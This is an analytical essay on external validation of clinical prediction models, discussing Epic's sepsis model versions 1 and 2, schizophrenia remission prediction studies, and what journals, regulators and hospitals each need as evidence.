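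Version 1 of Epic's model had fixed weights, so testing it in another hospital meant testing a finished model. Hospitals adapt version 2 to their own records. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 earlier visits and stays. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues tuned theirs, so the researchers say they cannot comment on how the model performs without tuning.

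The good results for version 2 are thus evidence for a procedure that includes tuning, and a hospital that skips this step can't rely on them. It can't copy another hospital's alert threshold either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37.

### The Epic model under test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of version 1. It covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64), whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

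In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply. Epic said that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

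The point about the threshold is weak. The AUC covers every possible threshold, so choosing another one can't improve on 0.63, and at a higher threshold the model would have missed more than 67% of cases. The study itself counted 183 patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, but the model raised alerts in 38 hospital stays for every such patient it identified.

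The difference in how sepsis was defined gave Epic a better defence. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used the CDC's surveillance criteria together with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs, and excluded scores generated after doctors had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two tests differed in their outcome and timing as well as their patients, so nobody can say how much of the fall to 0.63 came from moving the model to Michigan. The Michigan test was still closer to what doctors need, because a warning is of little use once they have acted.

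Epic released version 2 in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company switched to Sepsis-3, a definition that it said did not exist when it built the first model. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients in 2024 and 2025, with some sites starting in 2023. Across the four health systems, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, which did better at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 still used the original.

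The newer figures also have limits. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. The Michigan analysis left out 30% of patients with sepsis because they met the definition within an hour of arriving. Their blood counts were not yet available, and Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage. Live alerts may also have inflated the results, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. Their AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 is within the range Wong and colleagues found, so live alerts are probably not the main reason for the improvement.

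### Schizophrenia models that failed in other trials

External validation can fail even when researchers keep the outcome, measurements and timing almost identical. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs with 1,513 patients. Their models used 217 inputs, such as symptoms, blood tests and psychiatric history, to predict whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.50.

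| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients as in training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

When Chekroud and colleagues write that the models were highly accurate within their own trial, they are referring to the first row. Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred before any model was tested on patients from another trial. This drop, from 0.72 to 0.60, is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training patients. Only the further drop from 0.60 to 0.54 can reflect differences between trials.

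Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, argue that even this drop may be unrelated to such differences. They suspected that 217 inputs were too many for so few patients. To test this, they pooled patients from 18 trials and drew the training and test groups at random, so both contained the same mixture of trials. With 33 inputs, the type of model that Chekroud and colleagues had used reached a balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 columns of artificial data unrelated to remission, the accuracy fell to 0.54.

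They then trained a combination of five types of model on 4,384 patients, using only the 33 inputs. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 on other patients from the 18 trials and 0.68 on 1,508 patients from three trials they had kept apart. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports similar accuracy with two separate groups of patients, one with established schizophrenia and one with a first episode of psychosis. Models trained on either group predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.66.

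Hieronymus and colleagues chose their 33 inputs partly because these had looked promising in earlier analyses, which may have improved the results on the 18 trials. All their trials also tested risperidone or the closely related drug paliperidone. Still, their experiment shows that using too many inputs is enough to explain the failure. Chekroud and colleagues established only that a good score within one trial is a poor guide to performance in the next, not that predictions in schizophrenia can't carry over.

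An accuracy of 0.68 is also too low to settle a patient's treatment. In the three separate trials, 39% of patients went into remission. If the model was right about 68% of the patients who went into remission and 68% of those who did not, only 57% of its predictions of remission were correct.

### Does a model have to work everywhere?

McDermott and colleagues hold that a study is fully reproducible only if it passes all three of their tests, including the conceptual one. They argue that a result that hasn't passed the conceptual test may depend on hidden features of the original data that will be absent when doctors use the model. By contrast, Joseph Futoma and colleagues called broad generalisability a myth in 2020 and argued that a model can be valuable even if it works in only one place. Nigam Shah of Stanford takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always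 Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). Shah expects a model based on biology alone to work for everyone. In other cases, Shah would have hospitals share recipes for building useful local models.

Epic's history supports both sides. Epic sold version 1 to hundreds of hospitals, so its claim was broad, and version 1 would rightly have failed McDermott and colleagues' standard. Tuttle and colleagues report that version 1's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. The improvement came with a version that each hospital adapts, as Shah would recommend, but Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that in intensive care, simple models trained on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere.

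A hospital that cares only about its own patients can still learn from a test elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, pain and similar factors, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on the scanner and details such as the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned which scanners and orders were associated with fractures. It could have kept scoring well at the original hospital until the hospital bought a new scanner. A test at a hospital with different equipment might have exposed the problem at once.

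Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever simply "validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They cite a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the researchers would expect an AUC anywhere between 0.63 and 0.87 in a new group. This variation is a problem for McDermott and colleagues, because no list of tests can cover every condition that a broad claim includes. It is more useful to report how many places a model has worked in, and how much its performance varied, than to call it reproducible or not.

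Youssef and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose repeated local validation instead. The COVID-19 pandemic is a good argument for repeating the checks. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in Epic's sepsis alerts when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Validation done in 2019 could not have detected this change.

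Replacing external validation altogether would be a mistake. The Michigan study was a warning about version 1 for hundreds of hospitals, including many that had never tested it. Small hospitals may also be unable to run an adequate test. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital with 2,000 stays a year would need roughly 20 to 40 months to collect 100 to 200 cases.

Wu and colleagues report the view that conceptual reproducibility may be "ambiguous and unnecessary", and concentrate on technical reproducibility as the foundation for everything else. Conceptual reproducibility is ambiguous, but researchers can fix that by stating the five conditions in advance. A model doesn't have to succeed everywhere, as they say, but it does have to succeed on some new patients, because every patient a doctor uses it on will be new. They also go too far in calling technical reproducibility a prerequisite.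 The Michigan team did not need to retrain Epic's proprietary model to find that it missed two-thirds of cases. Code and data are most useful for finding out why a model fails.

### What a journal, a regulator and a hospital need

Journal reviewers should be able to check a paper's claims, because other researchers will build on them. To check computational reproducibility, they need the code and data or, if the records are confidential, an independent analyst who has access to them. They also need to see how much the result varies with new seeds and splits. They shouldn't demand an external validation for every new model. Van Calster and colleagues warn that such a rule encourages authors to report results from one favourable hospital and leave out the others. If Northside's team has tested its model only at Northside, the journal can publish the result as long as the title and abstract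 don't claim that the model works elsewhere. A paper that recommends the model to hospitals in general should include tests in several of them.

Regulators have to judge a product that many hospitals will use. McDermott and colleagues think that checking manufacturers' claims should be one of regulators' main priorities. The most important evidence is external validation of the exact version on sale, at sites that cover the range of intended patients, with results reported for the worst site as well as the average. When hospitals retrain the model, the regulator is approving the retraining procedure, so it needs results from several sites that followed it and a minimum standard that each local version must meet before staff use it. Regulators must also be able to rerun the analysis. They can inspect code and data in confidence, so protecting trade secrets is not a reason for a company to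 refuse access.

A hospital gains least from an exact rerun, which doesn't involve its own patients. Published external validations help it decide which models are worth trying. It should then, as Mass General Brigham did, run its chosen model silently for several months, using its own definition of sepsis and counting only the scores that come early enough to help. It should also use that period to set the alert threshold and find out how many false alerts staff would face. The hospital should repeat the check on a fixed schedule, and whenever it changes its equipment, its treatment or the version of the model.

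Once the alerts are live, accuracy becomes harder to interpret, because doctors who act on an alert can prevent the event it predicted. Suppose 100 of 400 alerts would have been right if nobody had acted on them. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of those 100 patients, only 70 alerts will appear correct, or 17.5% instead of 25%. A hospital that looked only at this figure might switch off a model that was helping its patients. To find out whether the alerts help, the hospital has to compare patients whose doctors see them with similar patients whose doctors don't, and count deaths and organ failure in both groups. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues designed their studies to make this comparison.
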